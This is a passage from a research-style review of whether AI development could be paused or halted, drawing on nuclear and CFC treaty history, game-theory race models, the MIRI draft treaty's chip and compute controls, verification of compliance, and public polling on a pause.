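| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Very low | Partly developed | A few large companies made most | Countries' reports and measurements of the air | About 99% phased out |

What a country could gain by cheating explains the success or failure of these agreements better than the strictness of their verification does, because larger gains create a greater need for checks. A secret stock of CFCs threatens no one's army, so countries could tolerate some uncertainty, and the Montreal Protocol succeeded with much lighter checks than Baruch had proposed for nuclear technology. Because a secret nuclear arsenal could decide a war, countries want thorough inspections of each other, but these are also the inspections they are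 least willing to accept. Baruch proposed the most intrusive system and got no agreement.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a partial exception. It lets inspectors into military sites and commercial chemical plants, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. However, Syria used chemical weapons after joining. By the 1990s many armies considered the weapons of limited use, so the treaty doesn't clearly show whether countries will accept such inspections for something they value highly.

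Four or five agreements are too few to show which causes mattered. The Montreal Protocol had almost every advantage, and no other case shows whether it would have worked without the trade rules, for example, or with hundreds of producers.

### Which nuclear lessons apply to AI?

Researchers who write about AI have studied the nuclear cases closely and drawn conflicting lessons from them. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, covering the technology's early years, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety rules.

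Researchers disagree about the value of secrecy. The physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to keep their research on nuclear fission quiet before the war, and Grace judged his success limited or ambiguous. The philosopher Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its security, and infers that a leading AI project could not count on keeping its ideas from rivals while it worked on safety. Zaidi and Dafoe think secrecy can do harm, because it prevents good advice from reaching decision-makers and damages trust between countries.

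People have also drawn opposite conclusions from the Baruch Plan. Boudreaux and colleagues take it as a warning that rivals will reject any plan that locks in one country's lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues want to revive the idea of international control because governments once took it seriously.

Several works consider an "IAEA for AI", which OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023, but most stress its limits. Software is harder to monitor than uranium, private companies build most AI, and governments do not agree on the danger as they did after Hiroshima. Mauricio Baker is more hopeful, arguing that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear ones if governments prepare early and concentrate on specialised chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) bases its proposal for pausing large training runs on similar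 controls on chips. The works on domestic safety rules are more optimistic than those on treaties, perhaps because a national regulator does not need a rival country's consent.

Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology is useful even where the two differ, because we can learn from why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is reasonable, but it makes the comparison hard to discredit, since it counts as useful whether or not a nuclear policy would work for AI. Hatz also left out works that discuss the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, so readers cannot tell from the review how many researchers reject the comparison altogether.

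## Why do attempts to halt a technology usually fail?

Most attempts to stop a technology lack the advantages that the Montreal Protocol had, and they face some of these seven obstacles. A technology's profits go to a few people, while its risks fall on many. Rival firms and states fear falling behind. Several people often invent the same thing at about the same time. Nobody can take back knowledge once it has spread, and users and investors defend technologies they depend on. Governments also struggle to define what they want to ban and to enforce the ban.

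### Private gain and shared risk

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article about environmental and safety hazards, explains that an innovation's benefits tend to be immediate and concrete, and that particular people can keep them. Its harms tend to come later and fall on everyone. Suppose a firm earns $10 million from a product that does $50 million of harm, spread evenly over 50 million people. Society would be better off without the product. But a ban would cost the firm $10 million, so the firm will fight it, while each victim would gain only a dollar and has little reason to campaign for it.

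Uncertainty makes restraint harder. The article cites work by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how many fish a fleet can safely take. Political pressure favours the optimistic estimate, so fleets overfish even under laws meant to prevent it.

The imbalance can also favour restraint, as it did with Covid challenge trials. The benefits would have gone to strangers, while officials would have taken the blame for any death.

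### Other inventors, and knowledge that spreads

One inventor's refusal often changes little, because someone else is close to inventing the same thing. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) gives several examples. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert Merton thought such multiple discoveries were the normal pattern in science. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, whose company Mechanize wants to automate all work, conclude that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses.

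That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because Merton's pattern covers only discoveries that somebody made and can't show how many possible ones nobody pursued. Drago, who runs an AI company, points out in *Technocalvinism* that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. Some historians blame a lack of draught animals, but Drago replies that people could have pushed carts themselves. A ban can also cover all the likely inventors at once, as the 1974 pause in gene splicing did.

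Copying an invention is usually easier than inventing it. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption by classifying it as a munition. According to Barnett and his co-authors, the effort collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. Societies do sometimes lose knowledge. Drago gives the example of Roman concrete, which nobody could reproduce for nearly two thousand years. But that loss was accidental, and a government would find it much harder to make people forget on purpose.

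In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed the technological completion conjecture, which states that people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology" unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases. He reasons that even a neglected capability becomes easier to reach as instruments and general understanding improve, until a tiny effort is enough or someone reaches it by another route. If he is right, a ban on one field can only delay such a capability.

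The conjecture is compatible with many kinds of halt. It has no time limit, so a delay of several centuries would not contradict it. It also concerns capabilities, so people can give up a particular technology if another does the same job, as they did when other refrigerants replaced CFCs. Nor does obtaining a capability mean that anyone will use it. Bostrom writes that the conjecture could be false if some capabilities are too difficult ever to achieve, or if people are able to develop a technology but never do. People who want a permanent halt are hoping for the second possibility, and Bostrom's argument gives a reason to doubt it but does not rule it out.

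### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a timing problem now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that people can control a technology early on, but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become slow and costly.

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) uses Collingridge's example of the car to set out his argument that a technology is hard to change by the time its harms are known. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. Those harms are now obvious, but changing cars means changing the many other things that depend on them. Once a technology has spread,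 its owners, workers and shareholders will also lobby for it. Competition makes change harder still, because rival firms concentrate on improving the established design and stop looking for alternatives.

Collingridge advised choosing technologies that are easy to correct, with small units, short construction times and little money committed in advance. Croy objects that this flexibility is expensive, and that nobody can tell how much of it is worth paying for if the harms can't be predicted. He also thinks most technologies fall somewhere between complete ignorance and complete entrenchment. For instance, an engineer in 1990 could have forecast the effects of electric cars far better than anyone in 1908 could have forecast those of petrol cars.

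Governments have controlled many entrenched technologies. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how regulators let millions of polluting cars onto the roads and only later made manufacturers clean up the exhaust. This was easier because scientists understood the pollutants, even when the engines were new. But carmakers could fit cleaner engines and keep selling cars, whereas a halt would have ended their business. The dilemma is therefore a stronger argument against a late halt than against late regulation.

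A halt seems to have the best chance before a technology has many customers. Germline editing and solar geoengineering fit this pattern, since opponents acted before either had an industry to defend it. But it is hard to know how long the opportunity will last. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) warns that governments may not be able to tell when they are about to lose the ability to restrain AI, and he recommends cheap preparations now.

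### Vague definitions and weak enforcement

A ban has to define what it covers. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hardest risks to manage. Lawmakers can define a ban by something easy to measure, but the measure may not match the danger. The American ban on supersonic flight was defined by speed, so it also covered aircraft whose booms would never reach the ground. Lawmakers can instead ban a purpose, but then a developer can claim a different one. The Soviet Union's biological weapons institutes said they were making vaccines.

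Enforcement is hardest between states. A government can fine a company or imprison a scientist, but it has few ways to compel another powerful government. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) argues that even if countries could reliably detect a breach of an AI pause, they could not enforce the pause on a large state that refused to comply. Inspections might at least reassure other countries, but the author expects governments to resist exposing their software and hardware to foreigners. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* makes the related argument that each side would have to slow down now without being able to confirm that its rival had done the same.

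### Rivalry as a game

Game theorists study rivalry by giving each outcome a number, called a payoff, and asking which choice serves each side best. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, begins with an arms race between two countries. Building a weapon lowers a country's payoff by 1. A country that builds alone can take 2 from its rival, for a net gain of 1. If both build, neither can take anything and each loses 1. In the table, country A's payoff comes first in each pair.

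| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| A races | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If country B holds back, country A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. If B races, A gets −1 by racing and −2 by holding back. A is better off racing in both cases, and so is B. Both therefore race and end up with −1, although both would have preferred 0. A promise to hold back doesn't solve this prisoner's dilemma, because each country gains by breaking the promise even if it is sure the other will keep it.

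The essay argues that superintelligence changes the payoffs of a race, because a country that builds it might lose control of it and destroy both sides. Suppose that each country values winning the race at 1, losing it at −1 and a catastrophe at −9, and that two racing countries are equally likely to win. The table gives country A's average payoff at two levels of risk.

| What happens | 5% chance of catastrophe | 20% chance of catastrophe |
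|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 0 | 0 |
| Only A races | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Only B races | −1.4 | −2.6 |
| Both race | −0.45 | −1.8 |

With a 5% risk, this is still a prisoner's dilemma. With a 20% risk, A no longer wants to race alone, because holding back gives it 0 instead of −1. But if B races, A still does better by racing too, since B exposes A to the catastrophe anyway and holding back would only lose A its chance of winning. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It has two stable outcomes, both countries holding back or both racing, and each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

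The game changes when the chance of catastrophe exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the loss from a catastrophe. Above that threshold, a player should no longer want to race alone. If a catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap* and call the race a trust dilemma. They argue that anyone who believes superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage should also expect the race to raise the risk of war between great powers.

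A government that sees little danger may not want an agreement. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players each score 2 per round if both develop unsafely and 1 if both develop safely. Developing safely leaves both better off overall only if the risk that builds up from unsafe development can exceed about 13%. Below that, both players prefer racing to developing safely together.

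These results depend heavily on what the modellers allow countries to do. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less attention to risk. In the model, cooperation becomes more stable as the perceived downsides rise above the advantage of being first. However, exactly one country always develops AGI in the basic version, so it applies to a slowdown but cannot test a halt.

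### When a moratorium pays

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, published in May, ask when a state would choose a moratorium out of self-interest. They define superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all economically relevant work. Two states each choose once between racing and pausing. The model has five quantities:

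- The capability gap is how far one state is ahead of the other.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing a safe race costs nothing, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of losing control, C, is how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be for both states, compared with a benefit of 1 from winning safely.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, measures how unsure the states are about what it takes to build superintelligence.
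- The safety level, s, is the chance that the winner's system stays under control. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, a 15% risk that the researchers base on surveys of AI experts.

Racing makes a state more likely to win but less likely to win safely. If its rival pauses, a state does best to pause as well once

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))q / (1 − s) − 1, where B = (1 − s)/σ.

Here q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and B measures the speed gained by racing. If the rival races, the threshold is higher:

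C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)q / (1 − s) − 1.

If two states are evenly matched (q = 0.5), with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, a state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. The formulas then give thresholds of about 1.6 and 8.9.

| Cost of losing control (C) | If the rival pauses | If the rival races | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Race | Race | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Pause | Race | Both pause or both race |
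| Above 8.9 | Pause | Pause | Both pause |

The middle row is another stag hunt, and in the bottom row each state would pause without any agreement. A smaller prize makes pausing easier, and reducing W to 0.7 lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty has a similar effect, because neither state can be confident that it will win by racing.

If one state is stronger than the other, it may pause while the weaker one races. Suppose the stronger state has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice. It will pause once C reaches about 1.4, even if its rival races. The weaker state will keep racing against a paused leader until C reaches about 3.6, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up.

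The "moratorium" in this model is a temporary pause that always solves the safety problem. If both states pause, one of them still wins the race, and its superintelligence is certain to be safe. The model's thresholds therefore don't apply to a permanent halt, in which neither state would get the benefits.

In the model, each country is also a single rational player, and both agree on the cost of losing control. Roussel and colleagues accept that real leaders face elections, that other countries may join the race, and that a lack of verification could prevent a pause that both sides want. They expect a moratorium to be harder with more players. As evidence that the perceived cost is rising, they cite open letters, polls and the creation of government safety institutes. None of these shows that a government fears losing control more than it wants to win. Two of the researchers are affiliated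 with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter.

Still, the model contradicts the claim that rivalry makes a pause irrational however great the danger. A leader who expected an uncontrolled superintelligence to kill everyone would presumably consider that harm far more than nine times as large as the benefit of winning, and would then have a selfish reason to stop. A payoff table cannot show whether leaders actually expect this.

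### Would a long halt need a police state?

In 2023, Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote the Mechanize essay, considered what it would take to keep AI paused indefinitely. He gave a 10–50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Governments might extend a temporary measure, as Germany did with its 2011 nuclear moratorium, which was supposed to last three months.

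He objected that a long pause would get steadily harder to enforce. Governments have failed to eliminate tax havens, and he expected a country that broke an AI pause to gain far more than a tax haven does. Breaking the pause would also get cheaper. The price of computing has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945, so even if a ban on hardware raised the price by 1,000%, about a decade of further progress could cancel the increase. Researchers also keep finding ways to train AI with less computing power. By one estimate, the amount needed for image recognition halved about every nine months.

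Much of this progress comes from small experiments and published ideas, so Barnett thought governments would have to monitor research everywhere and suppress what is ordinarily free speech. He concluded that a pause lasting more than a few decades might be possible only under a global police state, though he said this was uncertain.

Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote the AI Impacts case studies, disagreed. He imagined telling someone in 1978 that the United States would build almost no new nuclear plants for the next 45 years. That person might have predicted a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state. Instead, regulation stalled one industry while the rest of the economy kept growing.

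Heninger also doubted that banned research would move abroad. Most innovation in an industry happens in a few cities, and these clusters are hard to build, so when regulation destroys one, it typically doesn't reappear in another country. Even China's experimental molten-salt reactor is based on one that Americans ran in the 1960s. He expected money and talent to leave AI during a long pause, which would slow the improvements in training methods that Barnett had projected.

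The nuclear example supports Heninger only in part. Regulation was only one cause of the American slowdown, and other countries kept building. Barnett and his co-authors also objected in 2025 that countries could restrict nuclear power because they had coal and gas, so nuclear weapons are a better test of whether anyone can refuse a technology with no substitute. They dismissed the lack of cloned people as weak evidence, since cloning has been feasible for only a generation and would take decades to give any country an advantage. Drago complains that this reasoning is impossible to refute, because anyone using it can always say that a technology people gave up was not important enough.

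The two men are closer on shorter pauses. Heninger says most of the historical evidence is for pauses of about 50 years, which makes it useful for judging a 100-year pause but of little use for judging one of 1,000 years. He also doubts that a police state would last that long, because each new generation would have to be persuaded to maintain it. For a pause of a few decades, they mainly disagree about whether breaking it would keep getting cheaper. Heninger has a good case that research on training methods would slow if funding were withdrawn. His case is weaker on hardware, since people would still want faster chips for other purposes.

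## Would a halt be harder for AI than for earlier technologies?

AI has most of the features that made earlier technologies hard to stop. Companies profit from it, hundreds of millions of people use it, armies want it, and anyone can copy a finished model. But training a frontier model takes 10,000 or more specialised chips. Few factories can make these chips, and they fill buildings large enough to see in satellite images. Governments enforcing a halt would be able to count the chips, but they had nothing similar to count when they banned biological weapons.

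| Feature | AI in late 2026 | An earlier technology | Effect on a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit along the way | Companies sell each improved model | A nuclear aircraft was useless until it flew | Harder |
| Existing users | Hundreds of millions | Germline editing had almost none | Harder |
| Range of uses | Software, science, medicine, warfare and more | CFCs had a few uses, and other chemicals could replace them | Harder |
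| Military value | High | CFCs had very little | Harder |
| Copying | A finished model is a file | Every nuclear weapon needs its own uranium or plutonium | Harder |
| Leading developers | A few companies, mostly in two countries | A few companies made most CFCs | Easier |
| Scarce ingredient | Advanced chips | Biological weapons need only ordinary laboratory equipment | Easier |
| Visibility | Large data centres that use a lot of power | A biological weapons plant can pass for a vaccine plant | Easier |

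### Money, users and copies

A company can sell every model it builds on the way to superintelligence. When Kennedy cancelled the nuclear aircraft, customers lost nothing because nobody had one yet. Each model short of a machine that would kill its makers still makes money, even if, as Grace argued, nobody gains from building that machine. Peter Barnett warns that nobody knows in advance which model will be too dangerous.

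AI Impacts's 2023 estimate of annual funding for AI, about $100 billion, is out of date. That sum was small next to the value at stake in some of its cases of restraint, but Goldman Sachs projected that five American companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, and China's largest about $102 billion, as Heffernan (2026) reports in *United States vs China*. Much of this spending assumes that models will keep improving, so a halt would hurt investors even if people could go on using the models they have.

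The users themselves might lose less. Going by the figures in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, ChatGPT has more than 760 million weekly users, but a halt that applied only to new models would let them keep using the current one.

Governments expect military gains from AI, as they did from nuclear weapons, and they would be especially reluctant to let foreigners inspect their military data centres. As Joy feared, dangerous work can also look harmless. AI Impacts points out that the construction of a nuclear power plant soon becomes obvious, whereas a data centre training an AI model may look the same as one updating a search engine.

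AI differs most from nuclear weapons in how easily it can be copied. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The largest take up about a terabyte, small enough for a portable drive. A developer might need 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. Barnett notes that if a government said it had deleted a dangerous model, no one could check whether it had kept copies.

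Open-weight models are also close behind the best closed ones. Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that the gap was three to six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which suggests it could grow to nine. Many of the best open models are Chinese, and 80,000 Hours puts China's best models six and a half months behind America's. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

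Catching up might take China longer than that, because its developers partly rely on distillation, which means training their models on the answers of American ones. Heffernan reports a calculation by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that China would be about 13 months behind without distillation. If American companies stopped, there would be no newer American models to learn from. But a longer lead might not make a pause acceptable in Washington. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people there how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

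### Chips and data centres

Hardware is the best reason to think AI could be easier to stop, because chip-making is even more concentrated than CFC production was. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three firms dominate the special memory the chips need.

China is building its own chip supply chain, but slowly. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have less than 4% of the computing power of those Nvidia ships, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian trade report. Epoch AI also expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, as Heffernan reports in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*.

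Nobody outside China knows how much computing power it has. Researchers measure it in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip launched in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates about 2.8 million by two different methods but describes the figure as reliable only to within a factor of ten. The Institute for Progress gives 4.6 million for late 2026 and forecasts 8.8 million in 2027, about 65% of it from American-designed chips, according to ServerNews. Both sets of estimates include chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and depend on guesses about smuggling. The institute estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China.

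Counts of the world's AI chips are better but incomplete. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) identifies the owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced. Further work could probably trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Governments have started to cooperate on this problem for reasons other than a halt. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, which did not include Taiwan, agreed to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

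### How an enforced halt would work

Two rival states might both prefer a pause and still race because each fears the other would cheat. The most detailed plan for preventing this is a draft treaty published in November 2025 by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It would place a conditional pause, possibly for decades, on developing superintelligence, by which they mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They call this a halt, but governments would lift it once researchers had a long record of solving safety problems and broadly agreed on how to keep such a system under control.

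The United States and China would run the agreement, and each could veto any decision. The agreement goes far beyond the warnings about AI incidents that the two governments have been discussing. The first step is to find the chips, so every country would have 120 days to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a registered data centre. Owners would keep their chips and could go on running existing models. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and countries outside the agreement could not buy any.

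The second step is to limit training. The draft measures a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, called FLOP.

| Size of training run | Rule | Time to reach the upper end with 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | About a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, and developers may use only listed methods | About two years |
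| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden | |

Developers already train models with more computation than the upper limit allows. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. People could keep using those models but could not retrain them heavily.

Inspectors would then check what the chips are doing. They could install cameras, measure power use, or rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether it gives the same result. They could also limit the connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If inspectors could not tell what a data centre was doing, its operator would have to switch the chips off. A country that broke the rules would face sanctions first and, as a last resort, sabotage or air strikes on its data centres,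 and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

Much of what a halt would require is possible with current technology. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists 35 measures that a halt might use and classes 15 as facing no technical obstacle, including tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centres. Another 12 need significant work, and eight lack even a working prototype. Most of the eight involve building controls into chips or models, such as a chip that reports its own location. The draft treaty therefore starts with human inspectors, and its writers expect secure monitoring chips to take two to five more years. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) also concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, but that detailed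 rules for AI in weapons would face severe political obstacles.

The 2025 paper also proposes a simpler plan, to stop making AI chips. Rival states can easily see whether a chip factory is running, so they would need fewer inspectors inside data centres. But the plan would achieve less the later it began, because the stock of chips grows quickly. The paper cites forecasts of a tenfold increase in two years and a hundredfold increase by 2030.

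### Why a fixed limit goes out of date

Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed to train an equally capable model falls to a third of its previous level each year. After five years, it would have fallen by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. A training run at the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could then produce a model that would have needed 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the agreement began.

Governments could lower the limit as methods improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest doing so whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less computation than before. But after five years the limit would have to fall to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which 16 H100s could reach in three days. To make cheating take two years again, inspectors would need to monitor anything more powerful than a fifteenth of an H100, which would probably include gaming computers. Cheaper hardware would also make cheating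 easier. If prices fall by a factor of about 1.3 a year, the rate given in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the $500,000 cluster would cost about $135,000 after five years.

The threefold rate is uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a still higher estimate. The table applies Epoch AI's range to a model that now takes 10,000 H100s to train, assuming each training run lasts equally long.

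| Yearly fall in computation needed | What a fixed limit admits after five years | Time until 16 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 32 times as much | 9.3 years |
| 3 times | 243 times as much | 5.9 years |
| 10 times | 100,000 times as much | 2.8 years |
| 50 times | About 300 million times as much | 1.6 years |

A limit on training might itself slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some improvements save more computation in larger training runs. Two of them account for 88% of the total gain it calculates, on a logarithmic scale. If so, much of the measured progress came from companies training ever larger models, and would fade if they had to stop. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* adds that the largest advances needed a lot of computing power to develop and test. If either finding holds, assuming that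 progress would continue at its past rate through five years of a limit would exaggerate the danger.

But the evidence for this is thin. The first study extrapolates from small experiments to training runs 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI also thinks that better training data explains much of the progress, since models improved over the past year without much growth in training computation. Distillation would probably still work under a limit. In one early case, it preserved 97% of a model's abilities with 3% of the computation, and developers could keep distilling existing large models unless inspectors banned the method. A fixed limit might last longer than the threefold rate implies, but even at the lowest rate in the table it would fail within ten years, and MIRI's researchers want one that could last for decades.

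### The price of restricting research

This is why the draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or cheaper to train, along with research on training across many small sites and on better AI chips. The draft treats sudden discoveries as more worrying than steady progress because they would give governments no warning. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed to about a seventh, equal to two years of ordinary progress. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, could continue.

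Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 such methods. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. The 1974 pause in gene splicing also depended on a small group. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions more know the basics. This wider group would matter more if a few people with ordinary computers could make an important discovery.

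Under the draft, nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research, and violators could go to prison. Its precedent is a 1946 American law that makes some information about nuclear weapons secret even if a private citizen discovers it. The courts have not settled whether that law is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop a publication from printing how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

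The paper admits that the world would lose useful AI, that the United States would give up its lead, and that industry and financial markets would suffer. It aims to do negligible damage outside AI. That seems optimistic, because the draft restricts advances in making AI chips, and factories use some of the same processes for phone chips.

### Surveillance

Matthew Barnett warned that a long pause might need a global police state. Scher and colleagues at MIRI accept that governments could abuse the powers in their draft, but argue that the alternative is worse, since a private company might build a superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. They also suggest limiting each power to a narrow purpose and putting several countries in charge of it.

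The reply is more convincing about chips than about people. Counting chips in registered buildings affects few people, and inspectors already work full-time in American nuclear plants. Monitoring scientists' jobs and conversations is much more intrusive, and the draft would give two governments, one of them authoritarian, the leading role in the interviews. The comparison also assumes that superintelligence is coming and that its owners could control it. People who doubt either assumption have less reason to accept the surveillance.

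### Secret projects

A government might hide chips before the agreement began. Scher and colleagues think a cluster of 100,000 H100s would be easy to find, and one of 10,000 probably would be too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be difficult to find. *How to Catch a GPU* is more cautious and cannot fully rule out a deliberately hidden cluster of even 100,000. A cluster of that size could reach the draft's upper limit in less than three hours and 100 times that limit in 12 days.

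The chips in that cluster would draw about 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters* reports that Epoch AI already maps large data centres from satellite images, but says many below 100 megawatts may go unreported. Intelligence agencies can presumably see more. MIRI argues that a secret project would have to escape several checks at once, because inspectors would also have suppliers' records, power data and reports from whistleblowers. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* adds that a project spread over many small sites would be very unlikely to stay secret. These arguments are plausible, but nobody has tested them against a government that was trying to cheat.

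Inspecting AI would conflict with secrecy, as the Baruch Plan did. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* compares AI with the test-ban talks of 1963, when the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three. They could not agree, so the treaty did not ban underground tests, which would have required inspectors. The MIRI draft would allow up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country. Barnett answers that both superpowers later accepted intrusive inspections under the START treaties, despite deep distrust.

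A weakness of the draft is that the United States and China must both approve every surprise inspection, so either could block one on its own territory, much as the Soviet Union could have used its veto to block an investigation of its biological weapons. The other country would then have to rely on its spies. Researchers from both countries have begun to discuss what each might accept. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the available verification methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

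### Definitions

Critics also object that nobody can define what to ban. For legal purposes, the draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, an ability nobody could safely test. The treaty counts chips and operations as a substitute for limiting what models can do, because no one can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. It treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A technical body could change the limits at once in an emergency, but both governments would have to agree within 30 days to keep the change.

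Counting operations makes the rule enforceable, but it could miss some dangers. Developers can make a finished model more capable by letting it work on a problem for longer, which adds nothing to the training total. A different kind of AI might need far less computation. The draft also relies on a judgement from August 2025 that existing models could not do much to speed up AI research. Models have improved a lot since then, and 80,000 Hours describes Anthropic's 2026 model Claude Mythos as the first to raise serious national security concerns. Once a model can do AI research, governments would have to control how people use it as well as how companies train its successors. Controlling use would be much harder, because a few chips are enough to run the model.

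## Does the public want AI stopped, slowed or regulated?

Few people seem to want a complete end to AI, and those who rule out a stop often say the public wants AI guided instead. Many people would accept a pause, but how many depends on the alternatives the pollster offers. In one American survey from June 2026, support for holding back more powerful AI until it is safe ranged from 21% to 82%.

### Pausing and stopping are different questions

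Two pollsters questioned Americans in the same week of September 2026, when the heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown. From 13 to 15 September, the research firm Public First polled more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico. Respondents could say that AI is already good enough and developers should pause to reduce the risks, or that developers should carry on because the benefits would be significant. Irtafax (2026), a Ukrainian news site, reports that support for a pause ranged from 45.1% to 50.8% across the countries, and support for carrying on from 30.6% to 39.8%. Support for a pause was highest in Britain and lowest in Germany, according to *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, by the Romanian broadcaster Digi24. Digi24 describes the result as a majority for a pause, but even the British figure is less than one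 point above half, which is within the 2.2-point margin of error.

In the United States, 48% of 2,064 adults chose the pause, 31% chose to continue and 22% did not know, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). People who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 favoured the pause by 58% to 28%. Trump voters were more evenly split, at 44% to 40%.

YouGov interviewed 2,051 American adults for CBS News from 16 to 18 September. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, and more wanted to slow it down, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

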